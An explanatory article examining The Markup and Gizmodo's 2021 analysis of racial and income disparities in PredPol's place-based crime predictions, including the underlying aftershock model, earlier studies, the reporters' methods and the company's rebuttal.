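# The Markup and Gizmodo's 2021 analysis of racial disparities in PredPol crime predictions

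## What PredPol predicted and what was known about it before 2021

On December 2, 2021, two news organizations, The Markup and Gizmodo, published an analysis of more than 5.9 million crime predictions that a California company, PredPol, had sent to 38 police agencies in the United States. Reporters had found the files on an unsecured server, according to The Markup's *Crime Prediction Software Promised to Be Free of Biases* (2021). The predictions were concentrated in neighborhoods with more Black, Latino and low-income residents. The analysis was the first independent study of PredPol's actual predictions. Earlier evidence had come from the company's founders or from outsiders who had to simulate the software's predictions.

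PredPol was the name of both the software and its maker. The company became Geolitica in March 2021, but the software is still better known by the old name. It forecast where and when crime would occur, which is called place-based prediction. Person-based prediction, which forecasts who will offend, has different problems.

### The product

The software grew out of a collaboration between the Los Angeles police and the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) around 2010, according to the R Street Institute, a think tank in Washington. Two of the researchers, the UCLA anthropologist Jeffrey Brantingham and the mathematician George Mohler, co-founded the company.

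PredPol based its predictions on the type, place and time of past crimes. In a blog post answering critics, PredPol (2019) said the only other information it collected was a case number, and stressed that it collected nothing about suspects and no demographic or economic data. Its data covered only crimes that police had recorded, whether a member of the public reported them or an officer came across them. *Human in the Loop* (Isaac, 2018) cites research on the national survey of crime victims from 1973 to 2005, in which victims had reported 40 percent of nonlethal violent incidents and 32 percent of property crimes to the police.

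PredPol gave officers a set of squares on a map, each about 500 by 500 feet, or roughly a city block. These squares, called prediction boxes, were the places to patrol during a given shift. The Markup later examined the reports for Plainfield, New Jersey, in *How We Assessed the Accuracy of Predictive Policing Software* (2023). Each page gave a date, a crime type, a letter from A to D for the shift and a list of addresses marking the boxes.

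MuckRock's *PredPol manual offers a look into the world of policing pre-crime* showed, after a public records request, that the company's training guide urged officers to "get in the box". In the early Los Angeles trials, commanders asked officers to do this whenever they had time and let them decide what to do there. PredPol could also log when officers entered a box and how long they stayed. The company called these records dosage, and a 2015 PredPol promotional sheet shows "real-time dosage tracking" beside a running count of hits. A stricter measure is the success rate, which is the share of predictions followed by a reported crime of the predicted type in that box and shift.

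### The aftershock model

A large earthquake makes further earthquakes nearby more likely for a while, and some property crimes follow a similar pattern. Andrew Ferguson, a law professor who spoke at the workshop behind the National Academies' *Law Enforcement Use of Predictive Policing Approaches* (2025), gave two possible reasons: the same group comes back, or the place has some weakness that attracts other offenders too.

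PredPol's founders borrowed the seismologists' mathematics for this. Mohler, Short and colleagues (2015), in *Randomized Controlled Field Trials of Predictive Policing*, wrote the expected crime rate of a box as a constant plus a contribution from every earlier crime there:

λₙ(t) = μₙ + Σᵢ θ ω e^(−ω(t − tᵢ))

Here λₙ(t) is the expected rate of crime in box n at time t. The background rate μₙ stands for whatever makes the box chronically risky. The sum runs over all earlier crimes recorded in that box, and tᵢ is the time of crime number i. θ is the average number of follow-on crimes that one crime sets off, and ω is the speed at which the extra risk fades. (Add up one crime's contribution over all future time and the total is exactly θ.)

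As an example with invented numbers, suppose a box has a background rate of 0.01 crimes a day, each crime sets off 0.2 more, and the decay rate is 0.1 a day. One burglary yesterday adds 0.2 × 0.1 × e^(−0.1), or about 0.018, raising the rate to about 0.028. The rate falls to 0.020 a week after the burglary and to 0.011 after a month. A box with a background rate of 0.03 would outrank this one the whole time, even with no recent crimes.

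In the Los Angeles trials, the system re-estimated the model at 4 a.m. each day from the previous 365 days of records. The fitting procedure calculates, for each past crime, the probability that it was a background event and the probability that an earlier crime triggered it. It then uses those probabilities to update μ, θ and ω, and repeats both steps until the estimates converge. The twenty boxes with the highest rates became the day's predictions for each shift.

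Because the background rate counts for so much, the algorithm's boxes moved little from day to day, despite the aftershock part of the model. People who lived in one could expect to stay in it for some time. In the Southwest Division of the Los Angeles police, Mohler and colleagues found that 97 percent of the algorithm's boxes on an average day reappeared the next day, and 62 percent were still there thirty days later. For boxes that a human analyst drew, the figures were 27 percent and 3 percent.

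All of this describes the published model. The company did not make public the code it ran for its customers, so outsiders could not check how much the product differed from the paper.

### The claim of race-blindness

PredPol's formula does not use race, and the company promoted this as an advantage. In its analysis, The Markup quoted the company as saying that leaving race out "eliminates the possibility for privacy or civil rights violations" seen with other predictive models.

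That argument rules out only one kind of discrimination, in which a department asks PredPol to look for Black residents. But Americans of different races often live in different neighborhoods, so selecting places also roughly selects people by race. If a year of police records shows more burglaries in Black neighborhoods, the background term will be higher there and PredPol will put more boxes there, even though no one entered any data on race.

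A practice has a disparate impact when it falls more heavily on one group than another, whatever its intent or cause. This can happen even when the crime records are perfectly accurate, so finding a disparity does not explain it. The Markup counted predictions by block group, a US census area that usually has 600 to 3,000 people. It mainly compared the 5 percent of block groups in a jurisdiction with the most predictions (the most-targeted) to the 5 percent with the fewest (the least-targeted).

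The records are not perfectly accurate, and the direction of their errors is not obvious. Isaac cites a study of 26 large American cities in which people were more likely to report crimes where the police force was bigger, which would inflate the count in heavily policed places. Isaac also cites research showing that non-White victims were less likely to report crimes, which would lower the count in their neighborhoods.

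### The 2015 field trials

Mohler and colleagues tested the algorithm against human crime analysts in Los Angeles between November 2011 and January 2013, and in Kent, England, in early 2013. Each day the algorithm and an analyst separately chose the same number of boxes. In Los Angeles, officers then received one of the two maps at random, without knowing that there were two kinds. The Los Angeles trials covered 510 test days across three police divisions.

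The algorithm was clearly more accurate than the analysts. The fairest comparison uses days when officers did not have the map being tested, since patrols might deter the crimes it predicted. On those days in Southwest Division, the algorithm's boxes covered about 1.3 percent of the land and contained 4.7 percent of burglaries, car thefts and thefts from cars, compared with 2.1 percent for the analyst's boxes. Across Southwest and the two Kent divisions, the algorithm correctly predicted 1.4 to 2.2 times as many crimes as the analysts did.

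These figures are the share of crimes correctly predicted, not the share of predictions that were correct. The Southwest result looks much more modest by the second measure, since 4,680 boxes over 117 days correctly predicted 46 crimes, or about one for every hundred predictions.

The evidence for an effect on crime is weaker. Mohler and colleagues compared each day's crime count with the minutes officers had spent in the boxes, and estimated that an average amount of patrol in the algorithm's boxes cut crime by 7.4 percent compared with none. But they had randomized only the maps, not how long officers patrolled. Officers went to the boxes when they had time, so they could easily have patrolled less on days with more crime, even if the patrols deterred nobody. The same problem should also have affected the days when officers used the analysts' maps, but the link was weaker and not statistically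 significant on those days, which is some evidence in the algorithm's favor. That evidence is weak, because Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler conceded in *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (2018) that the estimates were too imprecise to conclude that the algorithm had reduced crime more than the analysts had.

Five of the seven authors who ran the trial, including Mohler and Brantingham, held stock in PredPol, and the other two worked for the police forces involved. They disclosed these ties. CEBCP's *Micro Places*, an entry in a university research center's catalog of policing studies, still grades the trial "Very Rigorous", but the R Street Institute says the conflict of interest tempers the result. The trial examined accuracy and crime but not race.

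### The Oakland simulation

Kristian Lum and William Isaac, of the nonprofit Human Rights Data Analysis Group (HRDAG), did examine race in *To predict and serve?* (2016). They had no real predictions, so they ran the published algorithm on Oakland police records of drug crime and noted which squares of the city it would have flagged on each day of 2011.

They chose drug crime because, unlike burglary, it can be measured without police data. They built a synthetic population of Oakland from census data and used a national health survey to estimate how many drug users lived in each square. By that estimate, drug use was spread fairly evenly across the city, but two largely non-White, low-income areas had about 200 times as many drug arrests as the areas outside them. Because the algorithm's predictions were based on police records, it would have targeted Black residents at roughly twice the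 rate of White residents, although estimated drug use was about the same in both groups. Lum did not blame the mathematics, telling an audience of scientists that the algorithm "did exactly what we asked", according to Science News' *Data-driven crime prediction fails to erase human bias*.

Lum and Isaac then tested for a feedback loop, in which police go where crime is predicted, record more crime there, and those records lead to more predictions. They assumed that patrols would find 20 percent more crime in the flagged squares and added those extra crimes to the data for later days. The gap between the predicted crime rates of flagged and unflagged squares grew wider than it did without the extra crimes.

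One objection to applying these findings to the real product was that PredPol did not predict drug crime at all, but the company's own entry on a police trade site, *PredPol Inc*, included drug incidents among the crimes it predicted. Another was that people do not always use drugs at home, so a map of where users live is a poor guide to where offenses occur. In HRDAG's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* (2016), Lum replied that about 65 percent of the recorded incidents concerned possession, and that most drug use happens indoors, in homes or at social gatherings.

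Police mostly learn of drug offenses by looking for them, but they mostly learn of burglaries because a victim calls. A feedback loop that depends on what patrols discover should therefore be much weaker where victims supply the data. In *Predictive Policing* (2024), Johnson, McKenzie and Wong describe a mathematical model in which officers choose between two areas in proportion to the crimes already on file for each. If every record comes from a patrol, and one area has even slightly more crime than the other, all the patrols eventually end up there. Burglary data clearly violate the assumption that every record comes from a patrol. HRDAG answered that victims' reports are also biased, since some communities call the police more readily than others. That is true, but it is a different mechanism, and the Oakland simulation did not test it.

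### The 2018 arrest study

The founders responded by examining arrests from their Los Angeles trial. Brantingham and colleagues compared the Black, Latino and White shares of arrests on days when officers carried the algorithm's map with those on days when they carried the analyst's. They found no statistically significant difference, either across whole divisions (p = 0.70) or inside the boxes (p = 0.40).

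Total arrests inside the boxes, however, roughly doubled on days when police used the algorithm. Brantingham and colleagues attributed this to the algorithm's accuracy in predicting where crime would occur. Arrests per recorded crime in the boxes were about the same on algorithm days as on other days in two of the divisions. In the third, Foothill, they were lower on algorithm days, at 8.5 percent compared with 14.9 percent.

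The finding of no difference is weaker than it sounds. Johnson and colleagues noticed in the same figures that in Foothill, arrests of Black people had risen 4.5-fold on days when police used the algorithm, compared with 1.6-fold for Latino people and 1.9-fold for White people. In Southwest, arrests rose 2.2-fold for Black people and not at all for White people. Foothill had few arrests of Black people and Southwest had few of White people, so these differences may be due to chance. But a test with so few cases could also easily miss a real difference.

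The comparison also sets a low bar, because the software and the police analysts worked from the same department's records and any bias they shared would cancel out. Brantingham and colleagues acknowledged that they could not tell whether the arrests were biased to begin with, and that they had no data on stops and searches that ended without an arrest. Comparing each group's share of arrests also cannot detect an increase that affects every group inside a box in the same proportion. If the boxes are mostly in Black and Latino neighborhoods, doubling arrests there burdens those neighborhoods, whatever the racial mix of the people arrested. That same year, a team led by one of the founders used data from Indianapolis to study the separate question of how much patrol each group would receive.

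## How the reporters measured the disparity and what they found

The Markup and Gizmodo had the reports that PredPol's software produced for police, whereas Lum and Isaac had to simulate its predictions. The reporters still had to decide which predictions to count and whose neighborhood each one fell in.

### The leaked files

Gizmodo found the reports through a page on the Los Angeles Police Department's website that listed PredPol reporting areas with links. The links led to PredPol's Amazon storage, where anyone could open tens of thousands of documents, for dozens of departments, without a password. The reporters copied the files on June 8, 2020, and again on January 31, 2021. The code behind each report contained the date, time and location in a consistent format, so the reporters could turn the reports into a database.

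The Markup's methodology article gives a total of 7.8 million predictions for 70 jurisdictions, while its news article gives 7.4 million. The larger figure may combine the two downloads, but neither article explains the difference. Both give 5.9 million after filtering, so the difference does not affect the results.

Six of the 70 folders were empty and ten held less than six months of predictions. Some customers were private security firms, one was using PredPol to predict oil theft in Venezuela, and another was using it to predict protests in Bahrain. The reporters kept only American city and county agencies with at least six months of predictions, which left 38. They then used contracts, press reports and the agencies' own answers to establish when each agency had used the software. For 20 of the 38, some predictions fell outside those dates, and the reporters deleted them. (The company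 still objected to the data, partly because of such predictions.)

The leaked data was still incomplete after filtering. Contracting records suggest that Lakewood, Washington, used PredPol in the same period, but the files contained nothing for it. The period covered ranged from 197 days in Cocoa, Florida, to 1,074 in Decatur, Georgia, and the average number of predictions per block group ranged from 8 to 7,967 across jurisdictions. Jurisdictions with the most predictions would have dominated a pooled analysis, so the reporters ranked block groups only against others in the same jurisdiction.

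### Matching boxes to residents

The files did not include information about who lived in the boxes. For each prediction, the reporters looked up the block group at the center of the box and attached the Census Bureau's 2018 survey estimates of race, ethnicity and household income for that block group. The bureau's tool failed to place only 780 of 110,814 locations. The average location came up in more than fifty predictions, which fits the persistence that Mohler and colleagues had found in the Los Angeles trials.

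Block groups are much too coarse for measuring who lives where the predictions fall. A prediction box covers about one city block, while the block groups in the data averaged 28 blocks and 1,600 residents. Their populations also vary widely, from about zero to 14,110 in *Elgin, Ill*, one of The Markup's data sheets for the analysis. If every box in a mixed block group falls on the same poor corner, the method attributes the predictions to everyone in the block group. The reporters also ranked block groups by their raw number of predictions, so one with more people or more land could rank higher just because it had more crime to predict. They had little choice but to use block groups, since the 2020 census figures for single blocks were not due until 2022.

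Survey estimates for such small areas have wide margins of error. The reporters therefore ran the analysis with the low, middle and high estimates of each population and published the lowest result, which is why many of their figures begin with "at least". Their findings for Black, Latino, White and Asian residents did not change significantly across the three estimates, but the low estimates distort the published population shares. In The Markup's *Fresno, Calif*, the four groups add up to only 73 percent of the city. The same practice probably explains why the news article described Birmingham, Alabama, as about half Black. The journalist Singal (2022) pointed out in *Liberal Condescension And Statistical Dishonesty Won't Help Crime Victims (Unlocked)* that the census figure is about 70 percent.

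The lowest figure is not always the cautious one, either. According to The Markup, the most-targeted block groups in Portage, Michigan, had at least seven times as many Black residents as the city overall. But dividing one underestimate by another can give a ratio that is too high. (The news article says nine times the city average, but in the account of the methods nine is the comparison with Portage's median-targeted block groups.)

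### The most- and least-targeted areas

The main test compared the residents of the most-targeted and least-targeted 5 percent of block groups with the population of the whole jurisdiction. The reporters also calculated a rank correlation for each jurisdiction, which measures how closely the ranking of block groups by predictions matches their ranking by, for example, White population. It runs from −1 (exactly reversed) through 0 (no relation) to 1 (identical). The table gives the median of the 38 correlations.

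| Group | Jurisdictions (of 38) where its share was above average in the most-targeted block groups | Median rank correlation with predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Black residents | 25 | 0.16 |
| Latino residents | 21 | 0.14 |
| Asian residents | 13 | −0.07 |
| White residents | 8 | −0.26 |
| Households under $45,000 a year | 27 | 0.27 |
| Households over $200,000 a year | 8 | −0.21 |

The pattern was nearly reversed in the least-targeted areas, where the White share was above average in 28 jurisdictions, the Black share in 6 and the Latino share in 7.

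In ten jurisdictions, more than 5 percent of block groups had no predictions, so the reporters chose the most populous of these for the bottom 5 percent. Including all of them changed the racial counts by one or two jurisdictions at most. The 5 percent cutoff is a bigger problem in small places. The top 5 percent came to 125 block groups in Los Angeles but only one in the smallest jurisdiction, so a small town's result can depend on the survey's estimate for a single neighborhood.

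A count of jurisdictions also doesn't show how large the gaps were. They were small in Los Angeles, where The Markup's data sheet lists White residents as 21.4 percent of the most-targeted areas and 25.1 percent of the city, Black residents as 6.0 and 4.5 percent, and Latino residents as 43.7 and 40.9 percent. The Markup's *Decatur, Ga* reports that the most-targeted areas were 40.8 percent Black in a city that was 13.7 percent Black. The Markup's *Salisbury, Md* shows a wider gap for White residents, who made up 10.8 percent of the most-targeted areas and 50.7 percent of the city. The count also gives Los Angeles, which has 2,515 block groups, the same weight as Decatur, which has 20.

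Ratios can also mislead when a group is small. The news article reported that Birmingham's most-targeted neighborhoods had about double the city's Latino share, but Singal noted that only about 4 percent of the city is Latino.

### Could chance explain it?

The Markup led its results with a larger number than any in the table. In 32 of the 38 jurisdictions, or 84 percent, "Black or Latino" residents made up a higher share of the most-targeted areas than of the jurisdiction as a whole. The strength of this evidence depends on what "Black or Latino" means. If it means the two groups combined, an algorithm whose choices had nothing to do with race would produce that result in about half of jurisdictions, and 32 of 38 would be very strong evidence that the pattern was not due to chance. If it means that at least one of the two groups was above average, the result is much more likely to occur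 by chance. Two independent coin flips produce at least one head 75 percent of the time, and in 38 pairs of flips, 32 or more pairs would include a head about one time in eight.

The numbers fit the weaker meaning. If the Black share is above average in 25 of 38 jurisdictions, the Latino share is above average in 21, and the two are unrelated, at least one should be above average in about 32. This does not prove that the reporters counted this way, and *Prediction*, The Markup's guide to their public code and data, does not define the phrase.

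The Markup's *Plainfield, N.J* shows why the difference matters. Latino residents made up 61.0 percent of the most-targeted areas and 31.0 percent of the city, while Black residents made up only 12.0 percent of those areas and 34.4 percent of the city. The least-targeted areas were 51.8 percent Black. Plainfield counts as a "Black or Latino" disparity under either meaning, although PredPol mostly sent police away from its Black neighborhoods. The data sheet still opens with the general finding that the Black and Latino shares were both higher in the most-targeted areas, because every sheet has the same introduction.

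The White figures avoid this ambiguity and are stronger evidence. If a coin flip decided whether the White share was above average in each jurisdiction's most-targeted areas, it would be above average in about 19 jurisdictions, and in 8 or fewer only about once in 4,000 tries. The reported count of 8 may be too low, because the reporters published the lowest of their three results. The low-income count suggests how large the error could be, since the text gives 27 and a chart heading gives 30. Even a White count of 11 would occur by chance less than once in a hundred tries. For the least-targeted areas, a count of 28 or more would occur by chance about once in 400 tries.

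The Black count is weaker evidence, since coin flips would produce one at least that high roughly one time in 27, and the Latino count of 21 is close to what coin flips would produce. But coin flips are a strict standard for these two groups. If a city's Black residents all live in a quarter of its neighborhoods, a neighborhood picked at random will have an above-average Black share only a quarter of the time, rather than half the time.

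The reporters also divided each jurisdiction's block groups at the median number of predictions. This comparison used every block group, so it depended less on one or two neighborhoods. Most White residents lived in the less-targeted half in 20 jurisdictions, compared with only 4 for Black residents and 7 for Latino residents. Most low-income households lived in the more-targeted half in 33 jurisdictions.

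### A consistent direction but a weak relationship

The Markup's news article summed up the results by saying that the fewer White residents an area had, and the more Black and Latino residents, the more likely PredPol was to predict a crime there. This is correct on average. When the reporters sorted block groups into tenths by number of predictions and averaged across the 38 jurisdictions, the White share of residents fell from the least-targeted tenth to the most-targeted, while the Black, Latino and low-income shares rose.

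The correlations between racial makeup and predictions were weak. Squaring a correlation gives roughly the share of the variation that two rankings have in common, which is about 7 percent for the White correlation of −0.26 and under 3 percent for the Black correlation. In a typical jurisdiction, someone who knew only a block group's racial makeup could not have made a good guess at how many predictions it received.

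The Markup acknowledged that the median correlations were low, but argued that they understate the disparity because block groups blur the differences between neighboring blocks. Blurring does usually weaken a correlation, but in some places a group's share of residents also did not rise or fall steadily with targeting. In The Markup's *Alexandria, La*, the least-targeted areas were 2.1 percent Black, the areas around the median 95.4 percent and the most-targeted 55.4 percent. Low-income households made up a smaller share of the most-targeted areas than of the city, although PredPol made few predictions for the wealthiest and Whitest areas.

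### Jacksonville, Texas

Jacksonville had 13 block groups, the fewest of any jurisdiction. In 613 days, PredPol issued 12,187 predictions of an assault or a vehicle burglary, almost 20 a day, for one block group with 1,810 residents. At least 62 percent of those residents were Black or Latino, and between 15 and 21 percent were White.

A prediction is one box on the map for one shift, so a neighborhood with several boxes on each of several shifts can receive twenty predictions in a day. That does not mean the software expected twenty crimes or that police made twenty visits. PredPol ranks boxes against each other and selects the top ones however low their expected crime rates are, so it would fill its maps even in a quiet town.

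PredPol told the reporters that Jacksonville had received repeat predictions because it had set up too many shifts for part of the period. That would inflate the total of 12,187 predictions. It should have much less effect on the comparison between neighborhoods, because extra shifts would add predictions all over town. At least 83 percent of Jacksonville's Black residents lived in block groups with more than 7,500 predictions, compared with at least 23 percent of its White residents. Repeat predictions would explain that gap only if they had fallen mainly on Black neighborhoods, and the company did not suggest that they had.

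### Public housing

The reporters noticed that many of the heaviest clusters of predictions were in and around public housing. They took the locations of 4,001 public and subsidized housing communities, homeless shelters and similar facilities from a federal database and counted the predictions there. In 22 jurisdictions, more than three-quarters of these facilities were in block groups that PredPol targeted more than the median. In ten jurisdictions, PredPol predicted crimes nearly every day on blocks with public housing.

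An important advantage of this part of the analysis is that the reporters could count predictions on a housing project's own block without relying on survey estimates or whole block groups. One Fresno block with subsidized housing received predictions on every day of the 837-day period, 4,730 in all. In Elgin, PredPol made about 2,900 predictions in 29 months for Buena Vista, a low-income complex with 111 units, and only 154 for a mostly White area about four miles north.

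The concentration varied by city. Elgin had 58 percent of its facilities in the most-targeted block groups. Los Angeles had 10 percent, which is still about double what an even spread would give. Salisbury had none in those block groups, although 73 percent of its facilities were in block groups above the median.

### Checking single blocks

To see whether the coarse unit had misled them, the reporters repeated the racial comparison with single blocks. The most recent figures for blocks came from the 2010 census, so they used only block groups whose Black, Latino and White populations had each changed by no more than 20 percent between 2010 and 2018. This left 135 stable block groups with at least one prediction, or 2 percent of all the block groups in the data. (The introduction to the analysis gives 131.)

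In 89 of the 135 block groups, Black or Latino residents made up a larger share of the most-targeted block than of the median block. The same was true in 36 of the 46 stable block groups with a White majority. In one of these, in the Northridge neighborhood of Los Angeles, every prediction fell on a block where almost all the residents were Latino. The main analysis would have counted all of those predictions as falling in a mostly White area.

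The Markup concluded that the disparities were even greater at this scale. But "Black or Latino" is ambiguous here too, and this time the result depends on its meaning. The observed count, 89 of 135, is well above the roughly 68 expected by chance if the phrase means both groups combined, but below the roughly 101 expected if it means either group. Elsewhere The Markup describes these blocks as having higher concentrations of "Black and Latino residents", which suggests the combined meaning. A related figure avoids the ambiguity by using White residents instead. The most-targeted block was Whiter than its surroundings in only 18 of the 50 stable block groups with a Black and Latino majority. This also suggests a disparity, but the sample is small, and neighborhoods whose population barely changed in eight years may not be typical.

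### The ten exceptions

Ten jurisdictions did not show the same trends in race and income as the others: Livermore, California; Calcasieu Parish, Louisiana; Forsyth County, Georgia; Boone County, Indiana; Temple Terrace and Ocoee, Florida; West Springfield, Massachusetts; South Jordan, Utah; Piscataway, New Jersey; and Farmers Branch, Texas. The reporters looked more closely at where the predictions fell in these places. In Farmers Branch, many were at sports fields, businesses and shopping center parking lots in affluent White areas. In Piscataway, many were for drunk driving and traffic offenses and fell along main roads near commercial areas. The method counted all of these predictions toward the people living nearby, even when the predicted location itself had no residents.

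The Markup gives no explanation for the other eight, though a police spokesman in West Springfield mentioned a shoplifting problem at a shopping plaza. In three of the ten (Livermore, South Jordan and Piscataway), every public housing facility was in the most-targeted block groups, so even in some of the places that did not fit the general pattern, predictions were concentrated around the poorest residents.

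The explanation for Farmers Branch and Piscataway is plausible, but it could also apply elsewhere. Poor neighborhoods have parking lots and main roads too, and the analysis would count a box on a discount store there as a prediction about the people living around it. The reporters describe this closer look only for the jurisdictions that did not fit the pattern. Without a similar check on the other 28, there is no way to tell how much of the disparity came from boxes over homes and how much from boxes over shops and roads.

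## Does the company's defence hold?

Before publishing, the reporters sent Geolitica their methods and data. Its chief executive, Brian MacDonald, agreed that the reports "appeared to be" PredPol's but called the data "incomplete" and "erroneous". He also argued that PredPol had put more boxes in some areas because residents there reported more crime. The reporters had good answers to the complaints about the data, but they could not settle the argument about crime because they had compared the predictions with where people lived, not with where crimes took place.

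### The complaints about the data

According to The Markup, MacDonald never explained what was missing, but he named two errors. One was that the files for at least 20 departments included "zombie reports", which the company had generated for internal testing after a department stopped using the software. The reporters had already deleted the out-of-date predictions for 20 departments, and they offered to let MacDonald check the dates. MacDonald offered them free use of the software on public crime data if they would report on that instead, and stopped replying after they declined.

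The second error was the duplicated shifts in Jacksonville, Texas. The reporters kept those predictions because the company had delivered them to the police. This was reasonable, and it made little difference to the main results. Those results counted each of the 38 jurisdictions once, so leaving Jacksonville out would change any count by at most one.

### Crime and population

The analysis showed a disparate impact, but a perfect forecast of burglary would also place most of its predictions in poor neighborhoods if most burglaries happen there. The analysis alone therefore cannot show that PredPol misjudged the risk anywhere.

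MacDonald's claim that people in some areas reported crimes "at a higher rate" could mean that more people there were victims, so the extra boxes reflected extra crime. It could also mean that the same number were victims but more of them called the police, in which case the extra boxes reflected only the calls. PredPol could not distinguish between these cases because police records were its only data.

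Even if the neighborhoods PredPol targeted did have more crime, that would not settle whether the pattern of predictions was fair. In a talk that appears in the National Academies' *Key Considerations for Predictive Policing Technologies* (2025), Rashida Richardson of Northeastern University argued that segregation had concentrated social problems in lower-income, non-White neighborhoods, which then drew more policing. On that view, predictions based on crime data reflect the effects of past discrimination.

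### Who reports crime

"We use crime data as reported to the police by the victims themselves," MacDonald told The Markup. He gave burglary and car theft as examples of crimes that people are likely to report. He was right about car theft. Tapp and Coen (2025), in *Criminal Victimization, 2024*, estimated from the national survey of victims that police heard about 75 percent of car thefts, but only 41 percent of burglaries and 48 percent of violent crimes. (Figures for a single year are rough. The estimate for robbery jumped from 42 percent in 2023 to 73 percent in 2024.)

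Low reporting would distort the predictions only if reporting rates varied, and they do. The Bureau of Justice Statistics' *Household Poverty and Nonfatal Violent Victimization, 2008–2012* (2014) found that 51 percent of violent crimes against people in poor households were reported to police, compared with 45 percent for those in high-income households. The Markup also cites the bureau's finding that White victims of violence report it less often than Black or Latino victims. This finding contradicts the research Isaac cited and would mean that police records overstate violence in Black and Latino neighborhoods compared with White ones.

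These gaps are fairly small. With the same amount of violence, a poor area would have about 13 percent more of it on record than a rich area. The figures also cover only violence, but many of PredPol's predictions were for burglary and car theft.

### How ranking magnifies a small gap

Because PredPol chose only the top-ranked squares, a small difference in the records could become a large difference in patrols. Suppose two squares have 100 crimes each, but victims report 50 in the first and 44 in the second. If PredPol can choose only one, it will choose the first every time, although both are equally dangerous.

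In practice, a few recent crimes could lift the second area above the first for several days, and a department with more boxes might cover both. But the basic problem also appears in more realistic simulations. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) describes one in which Akpinar and colleagues generated artificial crimes for Bogotá, Colombia, and removed some according to each district's reporting rate. Districts where victims reported less got fewer predicted hot spots, whatever their true crime rate. This happened with both a PredPol-style model and a simple moving average.

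The same report counts could also support MacDonald. If the two areas had 100 and 88 crimes and victims reported half of them in each area, the police would again have 50 and 44 reports. PredPol would again place the box in the first area, this time correctly. Since the predictions would be the same in both cases, a heavy concentration of boxes does not show whether differences in crime or in reporting caused it.

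### Officers' own records

PredPol's data also included incidents that officers had come across themselves, contrary to what MacDonald said. Outsiders usually cannot separate these from victims' reports. For example, the crime reports that Plainfield, New Jersey, later released did not show whether an officer or a member of the public had reported each incident.

Drug crime, the subject of the Oakland simulation, is the clearest case. The Markup found that four agencies used PredPol to predict drug crimes: Boone County, Indiana; Niles, Illinois; Piscataway, New Jersey; and Clovis, California. Piscataway received nearly 9,600 of these predictions. MacDonald said the company told new customers to leave out drug offenses and other crimes that depend on officers' discretion, but that customers decided what to add later. Piscataway's police chief did not recall being told this.

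The drug crime predictions undermine the company's claim that its data came from victims, but they do not explain the national pattern. Only four of the 38 agencies predicted drug crimes, and two of them, Boone County and Piscataway, were among the ten jurisdictions that did not show the usual trends in race and income.

### Testing the feedback loop

Semsar and colleagues looked for a feedback loop by simulating 300 days of policing in Baltimore with the city's real crime records. They compared PredPol's published formula with two simple density maps of past crime, one covering the previous month and the other a longer period. Each day the simulated police went to the forecast locations and detected some of the crimes there, which were added to the next day's data. An officer had a 50 percent chance of detecting each crime in the neighborhood, so two officers would detect 75 percent and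 three 87.5 percent. The researchers tested eight settings, varying the number of officers, the types of crime and whether victims' reports counted.

Semsar and colleagues found feedback loops with the simple maps as well as with PredPol. On average over the whole period, PredPol detected the most crime in seven of the eight settings and had the smallest gap between the shares of police sent to Black and White neighborhoods in five. They warn that PredPol's bias grew faster than the maps' bias and might overtake it in a longer simulation. In some settings, unlike in Oakland, the extra police went to White neighborhoods.

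The Baltimore result supports the company's view that PredPol was no worse than the alternatives, but the simulation relied on two doubtful assumptions. The first was that an officer patrolling a neighborhood would come across half of its burglaries, which is unrealistic, so the simulated feedback loop was probably too strong. The second was that victims reported 40 percent of crimes in every neighborhood, so the simulation could not show the effect of unequal reporting.

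### The fairer version that the company did not adopt

PredPol's founders had studied the disparity themselves three years before The Markup did. In 2018, Mohler, Raje and colleagues, in *A penalized likelihood method for balancing accuracy and fairness in predictive policing*, fitted a version of the aftershock model to crime records from Indianapolis. The model chose 50 squares a day, each 300 meters wide. Latino residents would have received two to four times as much patrol per person as White residents, and Black residents 1.5 to 2.5 times as much, depending on the type of crime. (The Markup's news article described this as up to 400 percent more, but four times as much is 300 percent more.)

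The researchers then built a fairer version. The usual method chooses the parameters that make the observed crimes most probable, which means maximizing a quantity called the log-likelihood, L. They subtracted a penalty for unequal patrol:

L − χF, where F = Σ (pₘ − pₘ′)²

Here pₘ is the amount of patrol per person in group m, and the sum runs over every pair of groups. χ sets how much weight equality gets relative to accuracy, and setting it to zero gives the ordinary model. With a large χ, patrol became nearly equal across the three groups, except for aggravated assault and burglary, where Black and Latino residents still received 20 to 35 percent more.

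The fairer model was much less accurate. Mohler and colleagues measured accuracy with an index that compares the share of crimes inside the chosen squares with the share of land they cover, so random squares score 1. The ordinary model scored 30 to 250 percent higher than the fairer one, depending on the crime. The fairer model still scored between 6 and about 15, far better than chance.

These results do not describe the commercial product exactly. Even the ordinary model in Indianapolis used each area's racial makeup to estimate its background rate, which the company said its product never did.

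MacDonald said the company had not changed its software because doing so would "reduce the protection provided to vulnerable neighborhoods with the highest victimization rates". It had also not given the paper to its police customers, because the study was academic and "conducted independently of PredPol". The second reason is weak, since two of the five authors had founded the company and sat on its board.

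The first reason is more serious, and Mohler and colleagues had raised the same problem. If biased arrests had inflated the crime figures in minority neighborhoods, they wrote, the penalty would help remove the bias. If people there really were victims more often, the penalty would move police away from those who needed them. They did not try to determine which was true in Indianapolis. MacDonald assumed the second, which is plausible for car theft but much less plausible for drug crime. He also wrote as if the company had only two options, although it could have chosen a smaller χ and given up less accuracy. The creator of HunchLab, a competing product, told The Markup that his company had evened out the number of predictions each neighborhood received.

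### Arrests and use of force

The reporters also tried to find out what police did with the predictions. They filed more than 100 public records requests and obtained about 270,000 arrest records from 11 agencies, 333,000 stop records from eight, and 300 use-of-force records from five. In all 11 places with arrest data, the most-targeted block groups had more arrests per resident than the jurisdiction as a whole. In Salisbury, Maryland, the rate was nearly seven times as high.

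Police also used force more often in the most-targeted areas in three of the five places with data. The rate per resident was nearly double the overall rate in Plainfield, more than double in Niles and more than ten times as high in Piscataway, though the news article gives the Piscataway figure as an arrest rate. With only 300 incidents across five agencies, these ratios may depend on very few cases. Rates per resident can also mislead in a commercial area, where police may arrest many non-residents.

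The Markup concluded that PredPol was largely recommending places where officers already made arrests. That is probably right, but it does not count against MacDonald's argument. Even with accurate records, arrests and predictions would cluster in the same places if both patrols and predictions followed reported crime.

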